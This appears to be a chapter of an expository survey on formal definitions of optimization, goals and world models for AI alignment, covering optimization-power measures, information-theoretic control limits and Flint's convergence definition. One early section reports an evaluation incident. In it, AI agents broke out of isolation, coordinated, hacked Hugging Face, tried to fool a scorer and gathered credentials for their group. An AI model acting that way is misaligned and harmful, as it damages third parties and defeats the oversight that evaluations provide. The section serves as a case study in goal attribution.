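# Formal models of optimization and of the structure of cognition

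## What is to be defined, and the mathematics it needs

Alignment theory is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Much of it rests on a few everyday ideas. A system optimizes when it pushes the state of things towards outcomes that rank high on some ordering. It has a goal to the degree that assuming it has one explains its behaviour. It has a world model when it holds information from which someone could predict the effects of its actions. These informal definitions are too loose for a proof because they leave open what counts as pushing, explaining or holding.

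*Defining optimization*, a web page by researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are), reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted and that people mostly rely on recognising one when they see it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a numerical reward, similarly has no standard mathematical model of an agent, although it has one of an environment.

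Arguments about dangerous AI rely heavily on undefined words such as "optimizer" and "goal". Proving that a strong optimizer of the wrong goal is dangerous would require a scale of strength, a way to say which goal the system has, and a class of environments in which the claim should hold. Another claim is that training may produce a model with a goal of its own. In one version, this model is a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for options scoring high on an objective it represents. To test this claim, an experimenter must examine a trained network and decide whether it is such a model. Without a definition, two competent people can examine the same network, disagree, and have no way of finding out who is wrong.

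### A dispute about what some agents wanted

A cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 shows the difficulty. AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software with a known vulnerability and asks the agent to exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described a break-in to steal the solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver".

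METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that within hours of making contact the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. The investigators told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that nearly all of the agents' effort went into trying to fool the scorer. One of the investigators, Cotra (2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*), writes that she had expected to find theft of answer keys.

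The figures are more mixed than either summary. An AI classifier read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and tagged their reasons for joining. Each agent could receive several tags. The classifier tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for roughly 30. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that its staff had no time to inspect the classifications in detail.

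There are alternatives to both descriptions. OpenAI also reports that agents adopted one another's goals, and that some stopped reasoning about their own task and gathered access and credentials for the group. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, says that the goal of hacking the site came from another AI agent, not a human. A commenter on Cotra's essay suggests more simply that the system was trying very hard to complete its task.

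At least four goals could each explain much of what the agents did: getting the answer, understanding the scorer, passing the test, or strengthening the group. These goals would lead to different behavior in other circumstances. An agent that wanted only the answer should have stopped once it had the flag. These agents continued, which is decent evidence that getting the answer was not their only goal. If the agents had been convinced that the scorer checked only the flag, an agent that wanted to pass the test would have submitted the flag and finished, while one that wanted to strengthen the group would have continued. METR could not run this kind of experiment because it had no access to the main model involved.

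Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe the general difficulty as one of granularity. Adding a condition to a goal makes it a slightly different goal, and we may never be able to tell from observation which of the two someone has. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a margin. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Granularity alone doesn't seem to support so strong a conclusion, because behaviour can count against some goals even when it is consistent with several others, as the flag example shows.

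### Behaviour and structure

A system's behaviour is what it does on its inputs, and its structure is how it computes that. *Behavior versus structure*, another page on agent foundations, illustrates the distinction with arithmetic. The expressions x + x and 2x define the same function, since they pair every input with the same output, but one uses addition and the other multiplication. Sorting is a better example. Quicksort and bubblesort return the same sorted list, but they follow different steps and take different amounts of time. Infinitely many programs compute any given computable function. Running time and length are properties of the programs, and the function has them only in a derived sense. It may have a shortest possible running time, but it has no longest one, because a programmer can always add useless steps.

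The distinction matters because testers see only part of a system's behaviour. Consider a device that receives twenty yes-or-no signals and answers yes or no. It has 2²⁰ possible inputs, a little over a million. A tester who checks a thousand of them leaves 1,047,576 unchecked, and 2 to the power 1,047,576 different functions fit every test result. The test results alone give no grounds for choosing among these functions, but knowledge of the mechanism does, because the mechanism also produces the untested answers. If the device takes a majority vote of its signals, a tester who knows that can predict all of the remaining answers.

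*Behavior versus structure* goes further and holds that agent-like structure implies agent-like behaviour in general, whereas agent-like behaviour on some inputs does not imply it. This claim needs qualifying, because behaviour also depends on the agent's beliefs. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. The drone's route planning may be faultless. Someone who knew only that it plans routes to an address would predict a safe delivery, and would also need to see the map to predict the accident. Relying on structure also has a practical drawback, since engineers often cannot tell what a trained network computes by inspecting it.

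### What a good definition should do

A definition should apply to physical systems. An AI system is software running on hardware, connected to a world that can damage or change it, with no natural boundary between the agent and that world. An ergodic system, roughly one whose trajectory eventually spreads over all the states open to it, cannot stay in a small target region forever. *Defining optimization* infers from this that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory, which a definition requiring permanence would miss.

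A definition should also allow for degrees of optimization. Levine asks what exactly increases from a thermostat that regulates a temperature, to a chess engine that plans many moves towards checkmate, to a human being who chooses goals and revises them over decades. Ideally, a definition would give the optimization's strength, its target, and its robustness, meaning how large a disturbance the process survives.

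The definition must also exclude something. One can claim that any system was aiming at the exact outcome that occurred. Likewise, any series of choices maximizes some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to that series and 0 to every other. A definition that accepts such moves makes everything an optimizer. Less contrived cases are harder. Screwing the cap on a bottle of water drastically shrinks the set of places where the water may end up, but hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer. Rajcic and Søgaard add the case of a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none, where random wandering is optimal because every route is equally good.

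The definition should be checkable, but rigorous definitions tend to be hard to check. A definition can settle in principle whether a system optimizes without providing a procedure for finding out. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) argues that the most rigorous definitions of goal-directedness are difficult to compute in realistic settings.

Finally, a definition should support theorems. For alignment, the most useful theorems would let us infer something hidden, such as a world model, from something observable, such as good performance over a wide class of tasks. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) shows that requirements of this kind can be treated mathematically. It proposes a graded measure and proves that the measure satisfies several stated conditions. The requirements on a definition still conflict, because simplifying a system until its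 properties are easy to compute usually means assuming away part of the physics.

### The mathematical vocabulary

Most of the examples can be set in one small world. A mouse stands in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. It makes two moves, each a push left or right. A push moves the mouse one cell in that direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it was. A push against an end wall changes nothing. After the second move, a hatch drops cheese into cell 4.

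The *state* is everything about the world at a moment that affects what happens next. Here the state is the mouse's cell and the number of moves it has made. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action, or the probability of each action, from the history so far. "Always push right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin each time".

A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. For example, a push to the right from cell 3 leads to cell 4 with probability 0.8, however the mouse reached cell 3. The process is fully observable if the agent sees the state, and *partially observable* if the agent receives only a signal that depends on the state. If the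 mouse is in the dark and can feel only whether its cell has an end wall, cells 1 and 4 feel the same. If it feels a wall, pushes right and then feels no wall, it must have started in cell 1. The mouse can infer this from its history but not from its present sensation alone.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can compare gambles as well as outcomes. If cheese is worth 1, a crumb 0.3 and nothing 0, then a fifty-fifty chance of cheese or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5, and the agent prefers it to a certain crumb. Ranking the three outcomes would not be enough to determine that preference. Assigning the numbers assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes, which Abel and colleagues question for values such as happiness and justice.

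*Regret* is how far a policy's expected utility falls short of the best possible policy's. Suppose the mouse starts in cell 3, and utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. The best policy, always pushing right, fails only if both pushes fail, so its expected utility is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The coin-tossing policy ends in cell 4 with probability 0.32, so its regret is 0.96 − 0.32 = 0.64.

The remaining concepts measure information. The *surprise* of an event with probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise and an event with probability one quarter has two. *Entropy* is average surprise, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). If the mouse is equally likely to be in any of the four cells, the entropy of its position is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to locate it.

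*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X | Y) is the average entropy of X that remains once Y is known. Feeling for a wall cuts the four possible cells to two, whether or not there is one. The entropy of the position falls from 2 bits to 1, so the mutual information between touch and position is 1 bit.

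*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average extra surprise from predicting with a distribution Q when P is true: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)). Suppose the mouse has felt a wall, so P gives one half each to cells 1 and 4, while an onlooker who missed this still gives every cell one quarter. The onlooker's predictions carry 1 extra bit of surprise. The order of the two distributions matters. If all four cells are equally likely but someone has ruled out cells 2 and 3, the divergence is infinite, because half the time the mouse is in a cell to which that person gave zero probability. KL divergence is central to modern AI. As Levine explains, training a language model to predict text lowers the KL divergence between human writing and the model's predictions.

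The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. Unlike entropy, which is defined for a probability distribution, it is defined for a single object. A record of a million pushes to the right has very low complexity, since a one-line loop prints it. If a coin toss decides the direction of each push, the record almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. This is because there are few short programs, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so in practice people use upper bounds and substitutes.

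### Four test systems

Any proposed definition has to give some answer about simple systems, and four are useful because intuitions about them differ.

The state of a marble in a bowl is its position and velocity. A marble released from rest anywhere inside the rim rolls back and forth, loses energy to friction and settles at the lowest point. After a gentle push, it settles there again. No part of the marble or the bowl senses anything or selects among options.

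A thermostat set to 20 °C has a sensor and a one-line policy: switch the heater on below 20 °C and off otherwise. This keeps the room near 20 °C over a range of weather. Levine imagines connecting the output to an air conditioner instead of the heater. The same policy would then make a cool room keep getting colder, because it runs the air conditioner whenever the temperature is below 20 °C.

The other two systems play chess. The first stores the rules and searches ahead. It generates sequences of its own moves and the opponent's replies to a fixed depth, scores the final positions, and plays the move with the best result, assuming the opponent also plays well. The second only looks up moves in a table. Its builders made the table by running the first program on every position that can arise in the first forty moves of a game and storing each result. In any other position, it plays the first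 legal move in alphabetical order. No storage could hold so large a table, but chess programs do use smaller ones for endgames with few pieces.

The searching player and the table make the same move on every stored position. The table is enormous, but its Kolmogorov complexity is modest because a program only slightly longer than the searching program could generate it. If the rules changed so that the checkmated side won, a programmer could adapt the searching player by changing how it scores positions, but would have to replace almost every entry in the table.

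## Optimization counted in bits

One way to measure optimization is to ask how small a target a process hit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, proposed this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He starts with a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a way of weighting the outcomes, which for a finite set can be plain counting. The score is the negative logarithm of the share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached:

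OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally weighted outcomes and a process reaches the fourth best. Four outcomes, or 1/256 of the total, are at least that good, so the score is 8 bits. The score rises by one bit each time that fraction halves, so the best outcome would score 10 bits and the worst 0. If the top four outcomes were equally good, each would score 8 bits.

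When some outcomes are likelier than others, the count becomes a sum of probabilities. Let p be the default distribution, meaning the probability of each outcome if no optimizer were at work:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(x′), summed over every x′ at least as good as x

The score then measures, in bits, how improbable it is to do at least this well by default. Yudkowsky concludes that a high score is strong evidence for an optimizer. A reader objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. If any optimizer in the area would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising by default. The objection seems right to me in substance, because the score accounts for how probable the outcome is by default but not for how probable it is if an optimizer exists.

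Inventing a preference after the fact can also inflate the measure. If someone tosses a coin thirty times and claims that a mind wanted exactly the resulting string, the score is 30 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is to treat a goal as worth supposing only if it shortens the total description of what happens, including the description of the goal. Specifying the string takes 30 bits, so supposing that goal saves nothing. A goal does shorten the description when disturbances make the intermediate steps unpredictable but leave the final result predictable. This rule excludes the contrived cases, but it makes whether a goal is worth supposing depend on what the observer can predict. Yudkowsky accepts this, and adds that a sufficiently powerful mind could model human brains as moving parts without mentioning goals.

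### The choice of baseline

The score depends heavily on p. For example, the mouse in the four-cell corridor starts in cell 3 and ends in cell 4, where the cheese drops. If the default is a mouse that tosses a coin before each push, it gets the cheese with probability 0.32, and success scores 1.64 bits. Success scores 2 bits if the default places the mouse in each cell with equal probability, 0.06 bits if the default mouse always pushes right, and infinitely many bits if it never moves.

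Plain counting doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to decide which outcomes to count. If 1,047,552 physically impossible outcomes are added to the first example and all ranked at the bottom, the fourth-best outcome goes from 8 bits to 18.

The measure can be tested on a gas. A million molecules sit in the left half of a box until someone removes a partition, and they then spread out by themselves. States rank higher the more evenly the molecules divide between the two halves, so disorder counts as better. In this example, 501,000 molecules end up on the left. If each possible total on the left, from zero to a million, has equal weight, only 2,001 of the 1,000,001 totals are at least this even. The gas then scores 9 bits, more than the process that reached the fourth-best outcome of 1,024. If each total is instead weighted by the number of molecular arrangements that produce it,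 about 95% of the weight lies on totals at least this even, and the gas scores 0.07 bits.

The second answer is closer to intuition, because the weights match what an undisturbed gas does anyway. But a chess program is also a physical system, so if the default includes all of the physics, the program's wins are what would have happened anyway, and its score drops to zero. The default has to leave out the optimizer and keep everything else. It is unclear what should then take the chess program's place. It could be random legal moves, a weak human player, or no player at all, which would lose on time. Removing the agent from a model of the world also requires already knowing which part of the world is the agent, so the measure is of little help in finding agents.

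Readers argued about this under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that compares several such scores. One complained that a programmer who knows where an algorithm will end up should find its output unsurprising, so the programmer's knowledge would make an optimizer count as a non-optimizer. The reply was that the calculation measures how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimizer, whatever the programmer believes. This answers the first complaint but not that of another reader, who thought that finding the right default was nearly the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a default that reflects this must already account for what makes tasks hard.

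The score also doesn't measure effort. If one button produces the best possible world and another produces a taco, pressing the first scores vastly more, although both are equally easy to press. Yudkowsky replied to a reader's similar point that he was measuring only the result, since a problem that one search method can't solve may be trivial for another. He suggests also counting how few of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one. Neither count distinguishes the searching chess player from the lookup table as long as both make the same moves, and a single outcome doesn't show whether the process would have reached it from other starting states.

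### Ranks and utilities

An ordering does not show how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities 0, 9 and 10. Reaching the second best scores 0.58 bits. It scores the same if the utilities are 0, 1 and 10, although the second best is now much closer to the worst outcome than to the best.

Averaging scores over gambles can also rank actions incorrectly. With utilities 0, 3 and 4, an action that guarantees 3 scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives 0 or 4 on a coin toss has an expected utility of only 2, but its average score is 0.79 bits. Even an action that leaves the default unchanged averages 0.72 bits, more than the action that guarantees 3.

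One reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defended ranks by arguing that optimization is just movement up an ordering, and that utilities are needed only for an agent that must choose between gambles, which natural selection never does. I think this distinction is fair, but it leaves the measure unable to score a policy with uncertain results. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) raises a related difficulty, which is that ranks cannot be added up over the successive states of a trajectory. One can use the worst or the median state instead, but choosing between them is another arbitrary decision.

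Bringing utilities in is harder than it looks. Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves every preference between gambles unchanged, so a score should not change either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing the share of probability with a share of expected utility, measured from the worst outcome w:

OP(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u(w)), over x′ at least as good as x / Σ p(x′)(u(x′) − u(w)), over all x′ ]

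This formula passes both tests of invariance, but it doesn't fix the three-outcome example. The worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum, so the second best scores 0 whether its utility is 1 or 9. The score also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. With utilities 0, 9 and 10, the best outcome scores 0.93 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of minus one million makes the three real outcomes almost equally far from the worst, so the score rises to 1.58 bits, Yudkowsky's original value. This contradicts the essay's claim that adding an impossible outcome with a hugely negative utility makes the score arbitrarily low. The dependence is a serious defect whether the score rises or falls.

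One measure, adapted from an earlier idea of Alex Altair's, divides the gain in expected utility by the absolute value of the default expected utility: (Eₐ[u] − Eₚ[u]) / |Eₚ[u]|, where Eₐ is the expectation under the action's distribution and Eₚ the expectation under the default. An increase from 1 to 2 scores 1. Adding 9 to every utility turns the same change into an increase from 10 to 11, which scores 0.1.

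A follow-up essay lists six conditions that a utility-based score might be expected to meet:

- It changes continuously with the probabilities and utilities.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive constant leaves it unchanged.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
- It is zero when the action leaves expected utility where it was.
- It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
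- The score of a random mixture of two actions is the corresponding average of their scores.

These six conditions allow only expected utility in other units. The last requires the score to be an average over outcomes of some number attached to each outcome. The fifth requires those numbers to rank gambles exactly as u does, so by a standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern they must be a rescaled and shifted copy of u. The fourth fixes the shift. The conditions contradict each other when u is constant, so that case is excluded. One score that satisfies the conditions is (Eₐ[u] − Eₚ[u]) divided by the difference between the highest and lowest utility. The conditions yield nothing comparable to Shannon's entropy, which was a new quantity built from probabilities.

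Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up the sixth condition. It scores an action by the smallest disturbance of the default that would have done at least as well:

OP = min KL(p‖p′), over all distributions p′ with expected utility at least Eₐ[u]

A second term of the same kind handles actions that make things worse. An action that changes the world without improving it gets no credit. Suppose good and bad outcomes are equally likely by default. An action that raises the chance of the good outcome to three quarters scores 0.21 bits. One that makes it certain scores infinity, because the bad outcome, possible by default, now has probability zero. Tossing a fair coin to choose between doing nothing and making the good outcome certain also gives a three-quarters chance, so the score of a mixture is not the average of the scores of its parts. If the two distributions in the divergence were swapped,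 making the good outcome certain would score 1 bit, as in Yudkowsky's measure.

### Utility as description length

Information theory also connects to utility in a different way. John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, defines optimizing a system as reducing the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. An efficient code gives short descriptions to states that its model considers likely. Given a utility function on a finite set of states, choose the model

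q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x′)

The ideal description of x takes −log₂ q(x) = log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Because log₂ Z is the same for every action, raising expected utility by some amount lowers the expected description length by the same amount.

For example, if one state has utility 1 and two others have utility 0, then Z is 4, and the model assigns probability one half to the good state and one quarter to each of the others. Their descriptions take 1, 2 and 2 bits. An action that reaches the good state half the time has an expected utility of 0.5 and an expected length of 1.5 bits. Making the good state certain raises the expected utility to 1 and lowers the expected length to 1 bit.

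The expected length is the sum of the entropy H(pₐ) and the divergence KL(pₐ‖q). Maximizing expected utility therefore combines making the world more predictable with making it resemble a chosen model. This view is useful because it makes results about entropy relevant to goals.

This construction doesn't supply the missing measure. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, one extra bit is one extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits without changing any preference. The construction also needs the sum Z to be finite. If each additional paperclip adds one unit of utility and the number of paperclips is unlimited, Z diverges and no such model exists.

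### What an observation is worth

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how far a controller can reduce entropy by observing a system. Let X be the state of the system beforehand, X′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's action. An open-loop controller chooses C without any information about X. A closed-loop controller uses feedback, so that C can depend on X. Write ΔH for the reduction in entropy, H(X) − H(X′), and ΔH_open for the largest reduction that any open-loop controller can achieve from any starting distribution. Then

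ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

One proof of the bound starts with the distribution of X on the occasions when the controller chooses a particular action. The action can lower the entropy of that distribution by at most ΔH_open, so averaging over actions gives H(X | C) − H(X′ | C) ≤ ΔH_open. By the definition of mutual information, H(X) = H(X | C) + I(X; C). Knowing the action cannot increase uncertainty on average, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C). Together these give H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C). Touchette and Lloyd's own proof instead embeds the system and controller in a larger closed system whose total entropy stays constant.

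The simplest example is one random bit and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. Without reading the bit, the controller cannot reduce its entropy, because a fair bit is still fair after a flip, so ΔH_open is 0. If the controller reads the bit and flips it whenever it is 1, the result is always 0, so the controller uses 1 bit of information to reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0. With a sensor that errs 11% of the time, the reading carries half a bit of information about the state. The final bit is then wrong 11% of the time, which leaves half a bit of entropy, so the reduction is again the maximum the bound allows.

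If the controller can instead erase the bit, setting it to 0 whatever it was, then ΔH_open is 1 and no observation is necessary. Friction similarly reduces the marble's entropy in the bowl without observation. A fall in entropy therefore doesn't prove that anything observed the system. To prove that, we need to know how much the available actions could have reduced the entropy without observation. Any reduction beyond that amount gives a minimum for the information the controller must have had. In a chaotic system where every available action increases the uncertainty by at least λ bits per step, a controller must gather at least λ bits per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

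Entropy also doesn't measure whether the goal was reached. If the goal is to set the bit to 0, setting it to 1 every time removes just as much entropy. In Wentworth's decomposition, the bound applies to the first term but not to how well the outcome matches the chosen model.

Wentworth has separately asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. When the starting distribution is fixed, it can unlock more than one, although the theorem is easily misread as setting a limit of one. Imagine a switch in a random position and twenty random bits, with a total entropy of 21 bits. The controller sends a signal, 0 or 1. If the signal matches the switch, all twenty bits become 0, and otherwise nothing happens. A blind controller that always sends 0 succeeds half the time and leaves 11 bits of entropy, a reduction of 10. A controller that reads the switch always succeeds and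 leaves only the switch's own bit, a reduction of 20, so the one observed bit adds 10 bits of reduction. The theorem still holds because its open-loop limit covers every starting distribution, including one in which the switch is certain to be at 0, where a blind controller also removes 20 bits.

Observing one fair bit can at most double the expected value of Yudkowsky's score, and observing n independent fair bits can multiply it by at most 2ⁿ. An agent that cannot see the bit can guess it and act as it would if it knew the guess was right. The guess is right half the time, and the score is never negative when it is wrong. The better of the two guesses therefore earns at least half the average score that the agent would get by looking. When the score is measured against a fixed default, the value of an observation depends on what it makes possible, which may be much more than the size of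 the observation.

### An axiomatic optimizer

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer without choosing a unit of optimization. The optimizer is a map Ω that takes a power k ≥ 0, a target value function g and an initial distribution p over states of the world, and returns a new distribution Ωₖ(g, p). It must have four properties. At zero power, the distribution is unchanged. The expected value of g never falls as k increases. As k grows without limit, the expected value of g tends to the supremum of g (its least upper bound), and the probability that g exceeds any given level below that supremum tends to 1.

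The last two properties are equivalent when g is bounded, as it is in all of the paper's results, but not always when g is unbounded. For example, an optimizer could leave nearly all of the probability on worthless states and place a shrinking remainder on ever more valuable ones, so that the average rose while the typical result stayed bad.

The standard example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A process that jumps straight to the best state at any positive power k also qualifies as an optimizer. So k orders the outputs of one optimizer by strength, but the same k can mean different strengths in different optimizers.

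The paper applies the definition to training that gets human values slightly wrong. Here f is the human value function and g is the agent's. The function g is *catastrophic* if, for every optimizer and every initial distribution, optimizing g drives the expected value of f to its lowest possible level as k grows. A weaker version, η-catastrophic, requires only that the expected value of f end up no higher than η.

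In the first setting, the world has finitely many states, values lie between 0 and 1, and training guarantees that f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states. If humans rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic g that passes this test exists exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which allows g to be wrong about one state. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction that has two switches and four settings. Humans value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. For a Boltzmann optimizer that starts from equal probabilities, the expected human value falls from 0.5 to about 0.26 at k = 10 and about 0.006 at k = 50.

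If humans rate some states as perfect and assign at least three different values overall, catastrophe also requires the agent to be wrong about every perfect state. With m perfect states, the agent must therefore be wrong about at least m + 1 states.

The result is worse in a continuous world, where some catastrophic g passes the test for any tolerance and any error rate above zero. The proof builds g by adding a spike to f at the worst state, so narrow that sampling almost never lands on it. In a third setting, the agent cares about every attribute humans care about and always prefers more of each, but trades them off differently. An η-catastrophic g exists exactly when humans value some point on the frontier of possible trade-offs at η or less. For example, a restaurant agent trained on both meals served and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction entirely.

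Cross and colleagues have the scale of strength, the goal and the class of environments that a proof of danger needs, but they assume the goal instead of finding it in a system. Their theorems show that catastrophic value functions exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spike unnatural and expect that the most natural functions to pass a strict test would be well aligned. Calculating the probability of a catastrophic function would require a distribution over the value functions that training produces. They consider a distribution that favours simple functions, but the probability of any particular function would then depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

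The results concern unlimited optimization power, so one response is to limit it. The paper recommends designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the best. If a quantilizer starts from a uniform distribution over all actions and samples from the top 1/1,024, no action becomes more than 1,024 times as likely as before, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 10 bits.

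## Optimization as convergence of a physical system

Scoring optimization against a default requires knowing beforehand which part of the world is the optimizer. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) removes this requirement by defining optimization for a whole physical system, without separating out an agent. It defines an optimizing system as a physically closed system that tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations towards a smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so if perturbed along the way. A configuration is the physical arrangement of everything in the system at one moment. The system must contain both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on.

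This idea is close to one in dynamical systems theory, which studies systems whose present state determines how they change. An *attractor* is a set of states that the system approaches from all nearby states and then does not leave. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system approaches it. In these terms, the target set is an attractor and the larger set is its basin.

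### Two worked examples

To find the square root of two, a program can minimize (x² − 2)², which is zero only when x is √2 or −√2. The slope of this function at x is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts with a guess and repeatedly moves downhill by a distance proportional to the slope:

new x = x − s · 4x(x² − 2)

With a step size s of 0.05 and a first guess of 1, where the slope is −4, the second estimate is 1.2. The slope at 1.2 is −2.688, so the third estimate is 1.3344, and the next three are 1.3929, 1.4096 and 1.4133. The true value is about 1.4142.

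Suppose someone pauses the program at 1.3929 and overwrites the estimate with 2. The slope at 2 is 16, so the next estimate is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. The program then passes through 1.3344 and 1.3929 again and reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if someone changed a central variable mid-run.

Overwriting the estimate with 4 puts it outside the basin. The next values are −7.2 and 64.6, and they keep growing without limit. With the smaller step of 0.001 that Flint uses, guesses beyond about ±22.4 diverge, a guess of 0 stops the program at once because the slope there is zero, and a guess of −1 leads to −√2. Flint's claim that the program recovers from any number the computer can store is therefore wrong.

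In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy calls the clause about perturbations redundant, because a perturbation that leaves the system in its basin only gives it a new starting point. This is true of a single perturbation, but repeated ones can keep a system from reaching its target without ever pushing it out of the basin. If someone overwrote the estimate with 2 after every step, the program would never get past 1.2.

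The other example is a team building a house. Flint imagines sealing the builders in a chamber with food, beds, lighting, a power source, materials, a blueprint and a reason to follow it. The people and the materials form one physical system. Its basin contains the arrangements in which the builders can work and the materials are usable, and its target set contains those in which a house matches the blueprint. If an intruder knocks down some walls at night, the builders put them up again the next day, but nobody will finish the house if the intruder scrambles the atoms so thoroughly that no builders remain. Flint describes a system that leaves its basin as dying, and an existential catastrophe as life on Earth leaving its basin.

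Some optimization algorithms do not converge in this way. A program can minimize (x − 3)² by using algebra to find where the slope is zero, without starting from a guess and improving it. Overwriting its intermediate results would produce a wrong answer. The computer still moves from many initial memory contents to a configuration that holds the number 3, but by that standard a program that only writes 0 into a memory cell would also qualify.

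### The hard cases

A ball in a valley and the marble in its bowl both meet the definition. Each still settles at the bottom after a change in position or velocity, but not after a change in shape, since a cube would sit still on the slope.

A satellite doesn't meet the definition, because a small push moves it into a slightly different orbit and nothing brings it back. Flint later lists a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, which is a loop that attracts nearby trajectories, but an orbit in empty space doesn't attract nearby trajectories. Satellites in low orbits do meet the definition, because air resistance makes them lose height and come down from a wide range of starting orbits.

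Billiard balls in motion also fail the definition, according to Flint, because moving one ball changes where they all stop. This depends on the target set. If it contains every arrangement in which all the balls are at rest, the balls reach it after any ordinary disturbance, because friction stops them as it stops the marble. The definition can't be applied until someone has chosen a target set, and it includes no rule for choosing one.

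A tree counts as an optimizing system. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and continues after losing leaves or a branch. Its final shape may differ, but every full-grown shape belongs to the target set. The tree does not divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Its DNA does nothing without the machinery of the cell and the water and energy that the rest of the tree collects. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it does not drive the growth of an individual tree.

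Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* presents the bottle cap and the liver as counterexamples to the view that a system optimizes any quantity that would be much lower if the system were absent or behaved randomly. A cap keeps water in a bottle, so on that view it optimizes for water in the bottle. Flint excludes the cap because the water starts inside and stays there, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. The target set is therefore no smaller than the basin.

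A person without a liver would soon have no income, and it is hard to think of anything the liver could do differently that would raise the income much. Still, it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes the person's bank balance. Flint accepts that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, but he says the question of whether the liver is the part that optimizes has no answer. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

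Filan, however, wanted a definition that someone could apply to a program's source code without running it, since one purpose of such a definition is to avoid running a dangerous optimizer. A definition that covers only whole systems does not apply to a program alone. An analyst also has to specify a computer and an environment, and the classification may change with the environment.

### Which configurations count

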